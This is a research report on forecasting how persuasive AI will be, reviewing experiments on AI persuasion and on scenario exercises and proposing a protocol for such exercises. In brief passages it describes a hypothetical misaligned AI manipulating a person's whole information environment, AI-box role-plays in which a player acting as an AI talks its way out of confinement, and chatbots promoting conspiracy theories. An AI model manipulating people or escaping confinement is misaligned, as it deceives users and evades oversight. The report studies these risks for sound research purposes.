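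The best evidence against the second claim comes from Reddit. Researchers in Zurich secretly had GPT-4o post on r/ChangeMyView, a forum where people invite others to argue against their opinions. According to Linch, its accounts ranked at about the 98th percentile of real users for changing people's minds. In a test by OpenAI, paid raters judged GPT-4o's written arguments on similar topics, and the model ranked at about the 78th percentile. The two percentiles measure different things, but comparing them gives no sign that GPT-4o was less persuasive outside the laboratory. The forum's users were looking for counterarguments, though, so the experiment didn't test whether AI can get the attention of people who aren't.

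Everyday chatbot use could avoid that problem on a much larger scale, because people start those conversations themselves. Simon and Altay cite a 2024 survey in which 7% of people used generative AI for news and information about politics. If each of them had one openly persuasive conversation, and all the chatbots argued for the same side, the population would shift by an average of 0.9 points. If the chatbots only slipped arguments into their answers, the eight-week experiment with hidden persuasion suggests about a fifth of that effect, or 0.17 points, which is still four to eight times the texting campaign's effect. Either scenario would require a developer, or someone who had gained control of its models, to push all users in one direction without being stopped.

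*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* takes this further and describes a hypothetical AI that also influences a person's allies and social media, so that it shapes almost everything the person sees. No experiment with a single conversation can rule that out. The scenario is a warning about future systems, and forecasting it would require estimating the probability that anyone gains that much control over what people see.

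Falling costs are a more immediate reason to expect growth. Simon reports that Chen and colleagues estimated the cost of AI persuasion at $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional methods. They also thought traditional methods were much easier to scale up. Cheaper models lower the cost of the conversations but not the cost of reaching people.

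AI can also affect a campaign without addressing voters. Some Republican campaigns used it to predict how voters would respond to their advertisements, according to Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026). If that helped them choose better advertisements, counting AI-generated content would not capture the votes they gained. AI would then be improving human persuasion, and anyone writing a forecasting question should specify whether that counts as AI persuasion.

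### Whether election results can test the claim

Tadepalli argues that if AI advertising worked, the party that used it most should have gained late support that the polls partly missed. Republicans did most of the spending, but polls in key races underestimated Democrats by about four points.

That is useful evidence against a very large effect. Suppose polling errors have a standard deviation of 4 points and average zero when AI does nothing. If AI had given Republicans a late swing of 4 points, a 4-point miss in the Democrats' favour would be about 22% as likely as if AI had done nothing. A forecaster who believed in such a swing should become much less confident in it. But if the swing had been 0.04 points, the same miss would be 99% as likely, so it should barely change the forecaster's confidence.

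The test has other weaknesses. Polls already count anyone AI persuaded before the interview, so a polling error can reveal only later persuasion. The two parties also differed in many ways besides their use of AI. In Georgia, for example, 93% of advertising money in the second half of October favoured the Democrats, which could have caused a late swing by itself. Polling errors can also arise when pollsters misjudge who will vote.

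A randomised trial could do much better, provided that it assigns people to groups after they reply. Suppose 1.7% of the people a campaign texts reply, and AI texting changes the votes of 1 in 100 of those who do. If the trial assigned people before texting them, the average effect would be 0.017 percentage points. To have a 90% chance of detecting it, researchers would need about 180 million people in each of two groups, which together exceed the population of the United States.

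If the researchers assign the chatbot to persuade or to chat about something neutral only after a voter replies, they need about 52,500 people in each group. At the same reply rate, that means texting about 6 million voters. Vector Political alone had sent 2.5 million texts by July, so a few firms together could manage it. Public records would show who voted but not for whom, so the researchers would have to ask, and the people who answer may differ from those who don't.

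## What scenario exercises do to people's forecasts

Scenario exercises often change people's forecasts, but there is little evidence that they make those forecasts more accurate. Participants work through or act out possible futures, usually giving estimates before and after. Organisers often hope the exercises will reduce overconfidence. In several experiments, however, people came to see whatever they had imagined as more likely, which is an improvement only if they had underrated it before. The best evidence of greater accuracy comes from a short course in scenario thinking and from role-plays of conflicts. None of these experiments tested forecasts of AI persuasion.

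The term covers several activities, which can have different effects. To examine a forecast about AI and an election, participants might:

- read a story in which a chatbot changes the result
- imagine such an election for themselves
- build several futures, including one in which voters ignore the chatbots
- suppose that their forecast has already proved badly wrong, and explain why
- act out the parts of a campaign, an AI company and a regulator

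### Imagining an event makes it seem likelier

In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (Carroll, 1978), 97 students imagined either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning the American presidential election of 1976 before it took place. Those who imagined Carter winning then rated his chances higher than the others did. In a second experiment, 93 students imagined a good or a bad season for a college football team that had just won the championship. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict that the team would be invited to a major end-of-season game, but the two groups made similar predictions of the team's record.

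Carroll also had some students explain the event they had imagined, but explaining it made no further difference. He concluded that people judge an event to be more likely when it comes to mind more easily. The gap between two groups who imagined opposite things doesn't show how far either group moved from what it would otherwise have said. Imagining an event may not shift every kind of forecast, since Carroll found no effect for the team's record.

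Imagining an event can change people's behaviour as well as their forecasts. *Self-Relevant Scenarios as Mediators of Likelihood Estimates and Compliance* (Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter, 1982) reports that people who imagined winning a contest or being arrested came to think it more likely to happen to them. In another experiment, some homeowners heard about the benefits of cable television and others imagined enjoying them. When later given the chance to subscribe, about 20% of those who had heard about the benefits did, compared with about 47% of those who had imagined them.

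The homeowners were imagining their own future, which they could bring about. Someone who imagines a chatbot persuading strangers can't control whether that happens, so the exercise may raise the forecast without making the event more likely.

### How probabilities come to exceed 100%

Considering many detailed scenarios can lead people to give probabilities that add up to more than 100%. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock had political experts consider scenarios for the break-up of Canada and for Japan's economy. According to a summary on the economics website Econlib (2006), the experts' probabilities added up to about 100% before the exercise. Afterwards, the average expert's probabilities for the possible outcomes in Canada added up to 158%, although only one of those outcomes could happen.

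The exercise also led the experts to raise their probabilities for events that didn't happen. The effect was worst among specialists in the subject whom Tetlock called "foxes", open-minded people who draw on many ideas and usually forecast better than those who rely on one big theory. This was presumably because they were good at thinking of ways each future could come about.

Because Canada stayed together, an exercise with so many break-up scenarios looked especially bad. If Quebec had left, the higher probabilities might have looked far-sighted. But the total of 158% would still have been a mistake, because the probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes can't add up to more than 100%.

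Suppose a forecaster gives a 5% chance that AI conversations will shift the result of a national election by more than one percentage point, and a 95% chance that they won't. In an exercise, she considers four possible main causes of such a shift: a campaign's texting bot, a popular chatbot that favours one side, a foreign influence operation and a companion app that endorses a candidate. Considered one at a time, each seems about 6% likely, which makes about 24% in total. She doesn't reconsider the 95% chance of no large shift, because nobody told a story about it, so her probabilities now add up to about 119%.

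| Outcome | Before | After | After, scaled to 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large shift, by any of the four causes | 5% | 24% | 20% |
| No large shift | 95% | 95% | 80% |
| Total | 100% | 119% | 100% |

Dividing each probability by the total makes them add up to 100%, but the forecaster's probability of a large shift has still risen from 5% to 20%. The new forecast has a better expected Brier score than the old one only if the true chance is above 12.5%, the midpoint of the two. She has learned nothing about how often large shifts happen, so she has no good reason to think the chance is that high.

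Correcting the total of a forecaster's probabilities can still be worthwhile. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* reports that analysts' probabilities also changed when researchers split outcomes into smaller parts. Making each analyst's probabilities consistent and then averaging across analysts cut the mean absolute error by 61%. That reduction reflects both steps, and averaging forecasts usually helps by itself.

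### Whether several scenarios reduce overconfidence

Giving too much weight to an imagined future could help when people's forecast ranges are too narrow. Schoemaker (1993), in *Multiple Scenario Development*, proposes that scenario planning works by using one bias to counteract another. People tend to find detailed stories more believable than they should, so a detailed story about an extreme outcome can lead them to widen their range to include it.

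His business students did widen their ranges after using scenarios. They were forecasting quantities such as profit margins and market shares, on strategic issues they had chosen themselves. But the study had no control group, so the ranges might have widened simply because the students thought about the question a second time.

Kuhn and Sniezek (1996), in *Confidence and Uncertainty in Judgmental Forecasting*, did include a control group and seemed to find the opposite. Their 186 participants read zero, one or two scenarios, then forecast a quantity over the next fifty years, such as world population or the murder rate in Chicago. Reading any scenario made people more confident in their forecasts, and those who read two conflicting scenarios were no less confident than those who read one.

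The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because Schoemaker measured the width of people's ranges, while Kuhn and Sniezek's result concerns ratings of confidence. Kuhn and Sniezek treated confidence and uncertainty as separate, and found that the number and type of scenarios did affect people's uncertainty about the quantity. Someone can give a wider range and still feel surer of the forecast, so an organiser who wants to know whether an exercise reduced overconfidence should ask for ranges and compare them with what happened.

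Scenario exercises affected professionals differently from either group of students. In day-long workshops run by Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014) for *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts’ Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, transport executives and officials judged possible investments for the next 30 years. At an American port, the experts changed 198 of 285 judgements after considering several scenarios, but their average confidence was 81% both before and after.

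The experts changed which investments they favoured. Each expert first worked with one randomly assigned scenario. When experts changed their minds about an investment that their group had judged useful in its scenario, 63% of the changes were in the investment's favour, compared with 47% of changes overall. This is partly circular, because the same experts cast the group's votes. Still, it suggests that whoever writes the scenarios has some control over the conclusions. Experts who had been certain of a judgement changed it only 37% of the time, about half the overall rate.

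The scenario workshops may have improved plans without improving forecasts. In Phadnis and colleagues' study of a federal agency, the share of recommendations for the least flexible way of investing fell from 65% to 50% after the workshops. Flexibility is sensible when the future is hard to predict. However, the researchers had no control group and couldn't check judgements about the next 30 years.

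### A case in which scenarios made forecasts worse

Accuracy is easier to test when the best forecast is known. In Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal's *When providing best-case and worst-case scenarios can be detrimental* (2019), 68 business students forecast demand for six phones and tablets from charts of the previous 20 weeks. Some students also received an optimistic and a pessimistic story about each product. The researchers made the charts by adding random noise to a constant 125 units, so the best forecast was always 125.

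Students who read no scenarios made forecasts that were off by an average of 16.9 units, compared with 24.3 for those who read mild scenarios and 23.4 for those who read strong ones. The scenarios didn't reduce overconfidence either. For the products with steadier demand, the standard deviation of demand was 12.5 units, but students' answers implied about 5 whether or not they had read scenarios.

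Goodwin and colleagues suggest that students focused on the story that matched the latest sales figure and ignored the other. After a good week, the optimistic story seemed to explain a rise that was only noise. A forecaster who has just read about a successful deepfake might respond the same way to a scenario about AI and elections.

The researchers generated the sales figures without using the stories, so the stories couldn't have improved the forecasts. The experiment shows that people can overreact to stories, but it doesn't show that all scenarios reduce accuracy, because a real scenario may contain relevant information. Goodwin and colleagues describe an older study by Schnaars and Topol (1987), in which optimistic, pessimistic and middling scenarios made people more confident but no more accurate.

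Adding an opposing scenario may not make forecasts more balanced. In *Contrast effects in judgmental forecasting*, people made a forecast based on one scenario, and some had also seen an opposite one. Seeing the opposite scenario made their forecasts more extreme in the direction of the scenario they were using, and made them more confident. An organiser who adds a reassuring scenario about AI to an alarming one may therefore make forecasts based on the alarming one more extreme.

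### Scenario training in a forecasting tournament

The best evidence that scenario thinking can improve accuracy comes from a tournament on world events. In *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (2014), Mellers, Ungar and colleagues randomly assigned forecasters to 45 minutes of scenario training or probability training, or to no training. Scenario training taught people to generate new futures, consider more possibilities and use decision trees. Probability training taught them to look for comparable past cases, average several estimates and avoid common biases.

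Over the 85 questions in the first year, forecasters with scenario training were more accurate than those with no training but less accurate than those with probability training. The table gives average Brier scores for people who worked alone. This version of the score adds the squared errors for every possible outcome, so it runs from 0 (best) to 2 (worst). Answering 50% to a yes-or-no question scores 0.5.

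| When people made the forecast | No training | Scenario training | Probability training |
|---|---|---|---|
| First week of a question | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Middle two weeks | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| Last week | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.29 |

Scenario training improved forecasts only slightly, and less consistently than probability training did. Among people working in teams, the scenario group did slightly worse than the untrained group in the final week, scoring 0.24 against 0.22 (lower is better).

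The course also warned people not to predict too much change and not to let the probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes add up to more than 100%. Tetlock, who also worked on the tournament, had seen these errors in his exercises. So it's unclear whether people benefited from generating futures or from the warnings. The course also taught a general skill, whereas most exercises immerse people in a few particular futures.

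In the second year, Mellers and colleagues kept the probability training and dropped the scenario training. Chang and colleagues studied a similar probability course, which took less than an hour and improved Brier scores by 6% to 11%. Organisers who have an hour for training have better evidence for using it on comparable cases than on scenarios.

### Explaining a failure in advance

In a premortem, people suppose that a plan has already failed and explain why. The psychologist Gary Klein, who popularised the method, cites a 1989 study by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington. According to a passage quoted in Collins's *The premortem*, the study found that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30% better at correctly identifying reasons for future outcomes.

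This goes beyond what the study measured. Mitchell, Russo and Pennington compared people's explanations for events that were certain or uncertain, and set in the past or the future. Whether an event was past or future made little difference. When people treated an event as certain, they gave longer explanations with more specific reasons, but the researchers didn't test whether those reasons were correct. A blog post by iDoneThis, a software company, repeats the 30% figure but also describes the main finding more accurately, as an effect of certainty.

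In a later experiment by Veinott and colleagues (2010), which Collins describes, 178 students assessed a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu outbreak. The premortem reduced their confidence in the plan about twice as much as listing pros and cons or listing only cons did. Confidence rose again after the students thought of solutions, most of all in the premortem group. The experiment couldn't show how well the plan would have worked, so lower confidence wasn't necessarily better.

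Premortems have had mixed results in tests of planning. According to *Improving Planning*, teams of army cadets committed fewer fouls in field exercises when they used a premortem than when they used a standard military method. But in a second experiment, 72 people who evaluated an engineering plan produced about as many reasons and solutions with a premortem as by considering the worst case.

A premortem also has to work differently for a forecast, because a plan usually fails in one direction while a forecast can be too high or too low. Someone who predicts that a chatbot will move opinions by 10 points, and then imagines that AI proved far more persuasive, will probably raise their forecast. Having them imagine the reverse too, as in the exercise of considering the opposite, should make the result depend less on which failure the organiser chose.

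### Acting out a conflict

The largest reported gain in accuracy came from using role-play to predict decisions in conflicts. Kesten Green and J. Scott Armstrong gave people descriptions of real conflicts, such as a nurses' pay dispute and a corporate takeover bid, and asked them to choose from a list of possible decisions. Random guessing would have been right about 28% of the time.

In a 2007 comparison covering eight conflicts, experts who relied on their own judgement were right 32% of the time, and novices 29%. For *Role Thinking* (2011), Green and Armstrong asked people to consider how each side would see the situation, but experts were still right only 31% of the time, and novices 33%. When groups of novices played the two sides and negotiated, 60% of their decisions across nine conflicts matched the real ones. It's hard to work out alone how each side will respond to the other's offers,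 but people who act out the conflict have to respond to them.

Green and Armstrong used only nine conflicts, which they selected themselves. Each forecast was also a choice among a handful of decisions, so role-play suits some questions about AI persuasion better than others. It might have helped with the AI Digest's question about OpenAI's persuasion rating, because the rating depended partly on the company's decisions.

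Role-play is a poor way to estimate how much a chatbot will sway voters. Someone playing a voter has to decide how persuaded to be, which is what the exercise is meant to predict. A person playing the AI also can't match the length and speed of reply that gave the AI its lead over the coached debaters. In the AI-box role-plays, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky played an AI trying to talk its way out of confinement and reported succeeding in three of five games. The players chose to take part and kept the conversations secret, so the results can't show how often an AI would succeed.

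### AI-written stories about one's own life

AI can now personalise a scenario for each participant. *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that asks people about their circumstances, writes the opening of a story about their life and suggests continuations as they type. In an experiment with 1,007 people, some participants used it to write about waiting 14 months to see a medical specialist because of cuts to science funding. In another, with 894 people, some wrote about a cyberattack on satellites. The comparison groups either read an expert's story on the same subject or used the system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity.

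| Effect of writing a personalised scenario | Compared with an expert's story | Compared with unrelated writing |
|---|---|---|
| How close the science-funding issue felt | 0.36 SD | 0.80 SD |
| Support for science funding | 0.16 SD | 0.10 SD (not significant) |
| How close the satellite issue felt | 0.38 SD | 0.90 SD |
| Support for satellite security | 0.54 SD | 0.67 SD |

The researchers measured concern and support by asking, for instance, whether participants could imagine the problem affecting them and how much the government should spend on it. The main measures didn't include the probability of a cyberattack or of a 14-month wait, so there are no forecasts to check against what happens, and the greater concern might be justified or excessive.

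A scenario can affect people even if they don't find it fully believable. Implausibility was the most common complaint about the satellite stories, but they changed attitudes more than the stories about science funding did. Ashkinaze and colleagues warn that the system could make even an invented risk feel personally relevant.

A scenario exercise of this kind can itself be a form of AI persuasion. Its effect on support for satellite security was larger than the 0.36 standard deviations that Velez and colleagues measured for an open conversation about basic income, although the subjects and scales differ. If participants raised their forecasts after writing such stories about chatbots that manipulate voters, the organiser couldn't tell whether they understood the risk better or had been persuaded to worry about it.

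### When an exercise might improve a forecast of AI persuasion

The experiments suggest that how useful a scenario is depends on the mistake people would make without it. In 2024, a scenario in which AI held conversations could have improved forecasts based on the levelling-off in how persuasive single AI messages were, because it would have drawn attention to the shift from messages to conversations, which the trend left out.

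People who worried about the 2024 elections more often overlooked how many people AI persuasion would reach. Another story about a deepfake that decides a close race would probably have worsened their forecasts, while a story about a texting campaign that hardly anyone answers might have improved them.

The organiser has to know which way people are likely to be wrong before choosing a scenario. An organiser with good evidence of that, such as a measured reply rate, could give it to the forecasters instead of running an exercise. Exercises seem more useful when nobody knows what a forecast has left out, because working through a future step by step can expose a missing step, and the forecaster can then look for data on it.

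Imagining a conversation with a persuasive chatbot also does little to correct people's judgement of how easily they are persuaded, because only a real conversation gives them a measured change in their views to compare with their guess.

If a participant's forecast probability of a large election effect rises from 5% to 20% during an exercise, the organiser should ask what new information justifies the change. A reply rate or an experimental result might justify it. An invented story can remind people of something they had overlooked, but it isn't evidence of how often that thing happens.

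## Running a scenario exercise on AI persuasion

A research group or policy team can test its forecasts of AI persuasion by having members work through contrasting scenarios and talk with a real persuasive chatbot, then scoring their forecasts against the results of an experiment they haven't seen. The procedure below is a proposal, since nobody seems to have tried this exact combination, though researchers have used most of its parts separately.

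1. The organisers choose an experiment whose results participants don't know, and write the questions.
2. Participants privately forecast how far a chat with an AI would move them, a typical other person, and the population in the experiment.
3. They read a page of base rates, meaning the effects that similar experiments have found.
4. They work through one scenario in which AI influence proves strong and one in which it proves weak.
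5. Those who consent talk with a persuasive chatbot about a harmless topic, and rate their views before and after.
6. The organisers debrief them and show them how much their ratings changed.
7. Participants privately forecast again.
8. The organisers score both sets of forecasts.

A randomly chosen comparison group skips steps 4 to 6. Both groups see the base rates, so a difference between them comes from the scenarios and the chat, or from chance.

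### Choosing the experiment and the participants

The safest experiment to forecast is one that is still running, because nobody can look up the result. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, Parry, Williams and colleagues had 77 people forecast a trial of whether language models help novices with laboratory biology. The median forecaster expected 27% of the novices with access to AI to complete three core tasks, but 5.2% did.

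A published experiment is easier to find than an unpublished one, but participants who follow the field may remember its results, so the organisers should ask afterwards who recognised it. Either kind of experiment should have several results to forecast, such as the persuasive effect on each of ten issues, because someone could guess a single result by luck.

A policy team will usually want its own staff to take part, since it relies on their forecasts, but outsiders are less likely to share the team's assumptions. In the biology survey, the superforecasters' median forecast for the same group of novices was 16%, closer to the actual result than the virologists' 40%. The groups were small and the differences could be due to chance, so this is a reason to invite a few practised forecasters but not to leave out specialists.

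### Asking for the right number

An organiser can easily ask for the wrong quantity, as a dispute over one survey question shows. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel is the Forecasting Research Institute's regular survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the public. In 2025, respondents read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. They predicted what percentage of the panel would, at that time, choose each description as the best match for what had happened. The experts' average prediction for rapid progress was 23%, which the institute first reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

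The chance that a scenario happens is different from the chance that a panel chooses it, as the blogger titotal explains in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*. Suppose someone gives rapid progress a 23% chance, and thinks the panel would be 90% likely to choose "rapid" if it happened and 20% likely if it didn't. She should then give a 36% chance that the panel chooses "rapid". The survey asked for a third quantity, the share of votes. Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, points out that a person could be 51% or 99% sure that 30% of the panel will choose a scenario, and would answer "30%" in both cases.

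The institute corrected its report to say that the average expert expects 23% of panel members to choose "rapid". The correction didn't fix the answers themselves, because some respondents probably misread the question too, as one superforecaster said he had.

The institute had a good reason to ask about votes. Votes can be counted, so the forecasts can be scored even if people disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true. titotal accepts this and suggests asking first for the chance of rapid progress and then for the chance that most of the panel will choose that scenario. In a 2026 survey, reported in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the Forecasting Research Institute used a clearer form of the second question, asking for the probability that more than half the panel will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists.

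An exercise on AI persuasion can avoid the problem by using an experimental result, which doesn't depend on a vote. Participants should forecast the average effect in percentage points and the chance that it exceeds, say, 10, rather than how many colleagues will call AI influence "strong". For the typical other person, they should forecast the median change among the other participants in the chat, which the organisers can measure.

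Both rounds also have to use the same answer format, especially for unlikely events. Bouchard cites a 2023 survey by the institute in which the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered in percentages, and 1 in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X" and saw examples of rare events.

### Writing the scenarios

It is sensible to use two scenarios. Using only one is quicker but pushes everyone's forecasts in the same direction, while each scenario beyond two takes more time and gives participants another chance to inflate their probabilities. The two should be equally long and detailed, and half the participants should first read the one in which AI persuasion is weak. Neither should mention an effect size, because participants could anchor on it.

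The weak scenario also has to be weak enough to suit people who expect very little from AI. Bouchard objected that even the panel's "slow" scenario included robots that could load a dishwasher, and that respondents had no lower option. Connacher Murphy, who co-wrote the report, replied that respondents were choosing the "best matching" scenario, so the slow one covered anything slower, and that some people thought it had already happened. AI's results in mathematics have since gone well beyond the slow scenario, in which it rarely finds new solutions to hard problems. But the institute would have had to give some respondents a different set of scenarios to find out whether the choice of scenarios swayed their answers. For persuasion, the weak scenario could be one in which most people ignore the chatbot and the rest barely change their minds.

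Participants can also use scenarios to find out why they disagree. In 2025 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, ran a pilot survey with the Forecasting Research Institute. Eight experts and ten superforecasters estimated the chance that AI progress would become at least three times faster before 2029. They then estimated that chance again, assuming AI had reached various milestones.

| Assumption | Experts' median | Superforecasters' median |
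|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 8% |
| AI beats human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects | 20.5% | 18% |

The assumption closed most of the gap, which suggests that the groups disagreed mainly about whether AI would be able to do such projects. They would have learned little from a high score on a test of day-long tasks, because many already expected such a score by 2027. The groups also disagreed about whether faster progress would lead to extreme events, such as a disaster on the scale of COVID. That disagreement remained when they assumed faster progress, so it must have another cause.

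The medians are fragile because only 18 people took part, and some of their answers differed by several orders of magnitude. METR also found signs that participants had interpreted the terms differently. But a small team can use the method to understand its own disagreements, even if the numbers wouldn't generalise.

Suppose one participant gives a 2% chance that chatbots will shift an election by a percentage point, and another gives 20%. The organiser could ask both to assume a field trial found that 30% of voters reply to a campaign's chatbot. If their forecasts then nearly match, they were disagreeing about how many voters chatbots would reach, and the team should look for data on reply rates. If the gap remains, the organiser can try a different assumption, such as a large effect that lasts a year.

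The Forecasting Research Institute has since used the panel's scenarios in this way. In its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 1% chance of a global AI-related catastrophe by 2050 if progress to 2030 is slow, and 5% if it is rapid. Asking for a forecast under each scenario avoids having to ask which scenario is the best match.

### The conversation with the chatbot

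The chat lets participants compare the measured change in their opinions with what they expected. A suitable topic is a low-stakes one on which people have mild opinions, such as whether a town should let its roadside grass grow long in summer. People may change their minds more easily about grass than about immigration, so the organisers should warn participants not to use their own change to predict how much AI would shift political opinions.

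The contest between AI and expert persuaders provides a tested format for the exercise. Hackenburg and colleagues averaged each person's answers to three questions on a scale from 0 to 100, which is less noisy than a single rating. Conversations lasted two to ten turns, and people could end them after the second. Participants in the exercise should also re-rate a topic they haven't discussed, to show how much their answers drift without a conversation about it. In a large group, organisers can randomly assign some people to a neutral chat instead.

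A team that works on AI is unlikely to react to AI persuasion as the public would. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had AI argue for or against conspiracy theories that participants were unsure about. People who trusted AI more changed their beliefs more, while frequent users of AI changed theirs less.

### Consent and debriefing

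Participants should know beforehand that the chatbot will try to change their minds, that it may get facts wrong, and that they can stop at any time. Researchers differ on whether to disclose that the persuader is an AI. In *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (2026), debaters learned only afterwards whether they had faced a person or a machine, which made the comparison fairer. A scenario exercise doesn't make that comparison, so there is little reason to hide the AI. Costello and colleagues didn't hide it, and it still raised belief in conspiracy theories by 13.6 points in their first experiment.

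They also found that telling a model to use only accurate arguments made it much less effective at promoting conspiracy theories, but left it about as effective at arguing against them. There are honest arguments on both sides of the question about roadside grass, so the same instruction should make the model only slightly less persuasive in the exercise and leave fewer false claims to correct afterwards.

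Staff may find it hard to refuse to take part when their employer organises the exercise. Someone outside the management chain should collect consent and keep the records under anonymous codes, and managers should see only group results. Chat transcripts need particular care because they often contain personal data, and because someone could use transcripts labelled with their effects to train more persuasive models. Hackenburg and colleagues released only examples for these reasons. Universities and public bodies will usually also require an ethics review.

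Costello and colleagues debriefed everyone whom the AI had encouraged to believe a conspiracy theory. These participants first read that the AI might have used false information, then talked to a second AI, which had the full transcript and rebutted each false claim. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started.

That was a good result because nearly all the theories were false. For roadside grass, the same result would mean that the debriefing had persuaded people of the opposite view. The organisers should instead correct any false claims, give the best arguments for the other side and take a third rating. This rating doesn't have to match the first, since people may have heard a good argument.

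Before the organisers show them their measured change, participants write down how much they think they changed.

### Discussion before or after the second forecast

Participants should record their second forecast privately before discussing it, as members of an expert panel should. They can then discuss their reasons, which spreads information that only one person has, and make a third forecast. The organisers score this third forecast separately.

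A middle course is the Delphi method, which *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes as building consensus through repeated rounds of anonymous feedback. People see each other's numbers and reasons without knowing whose they are, so a director's forecast counts for no more than an intern's. The method takes longer, and a group can agree on a forecast that is wrong. Parry and colleagues surveyed 65 of their forecasters again after showing them the trial's results and each other's forecasts. The forecasters' views on the risk of a major disease outbreak moved much closer together, but the survey can't separate the effect of seeing the results from the effect of seeing the other forecasts.

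### An invented example

In this invented example, six people forecast the average effect of one AI chat in an experiment they haven't seen. The effect turns out to be 9 percentage points. The brackets give each person's 90% range.

| Participant | Before | After | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2 (0 to 4) | 7 (2 to 12) | −7 | −2 |
| Ben | 4 (1 to 7) | 8 (3 to 13) | −5 | −1 |
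| Chloe | 5 (2 to 10) | 10 (5 to 15) | −4 | +1 |
| Dev | 6 (4 to 8) | 13 (10 to 16) | −3 | +4 |
| Ella | 12 (8 to 16) | 12 (11 to 13) | +3 | +3 |
| Finn | 15 (10 to 20) | 20 (14 to 26) | +6 | +11 |

The average error ignores the signs, while the bias keeps them.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average error | 4.7 pp | 3.7 pp |
| Bias | −1.7 pp | +2.7 pp |
| Ranges that contain the result | 2 of 6 | 3 of 6 |

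The typical participant became more accurate, but the group's average forecast rose from 7.3 to 11.7 points and became less accurate. The exercise would therefore help a team that uses individual forecasts, but not one that averages them.

Ella's best guess was 3 points too high both times, but she was more confident the second time and narrowed her range so much that it no longer contained the result. The scoring rule penalizes both wide ranges and misses, and her score worsened from 8 to 42. If the organisers had asked only for a best guess, they would have seen no change.

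Luck also explains much of the improvement in average error. Five of the six forecasters raised their forecasts by 4 to 7 points, regardless of their first forecasts. If the true effect had been 4 points, the same changes would have increased the average error from 4.0 to 7.7 points. An exercise that only pushes forecasts up will seem to work whenever the first forecasts were too low, so the team needs to repeat it with some experiments that found large effects and some that found small ones.

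Groups of six are too small to show what effect the scenarios and chat had. If the average error fell by 2 points in a comparison group of six and by 1 point in this group, the difference could be due to chance rather than harm from the scenarios and chat. If changes in error vary as much as they do here, the organisers would need about 74 people in each group to have a 90% chance of detecting a true difference of 2 points.

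### Signs of failure

- Nearly everyone moves towards the most vivid story, as five of the six did here. If people who read the stories in the opposite order move the other way, they are probably responding to the stories rather than to evidence.
- Participants explain their new forecasts with details that the organisers made up, such as a reply rate from a scenario.
- The forecast for the population moves in step with the participant's own change in the chat.
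- Forecasts move closer together but no closer to the result.
- Ranges become narrower although nobody can name a new fact that justifies it.
- Probabilities for outcomes that exclude each other add up to more than 100%.
- Participants describe the question differently when the organisers ask them to restate it. The organisers should discard those answers, because correcting the report afterwards can't recover what people meant.
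- The comparison group improves just as much. The team can then drop the scenarios and the chat next time and hand out the page of base rates.
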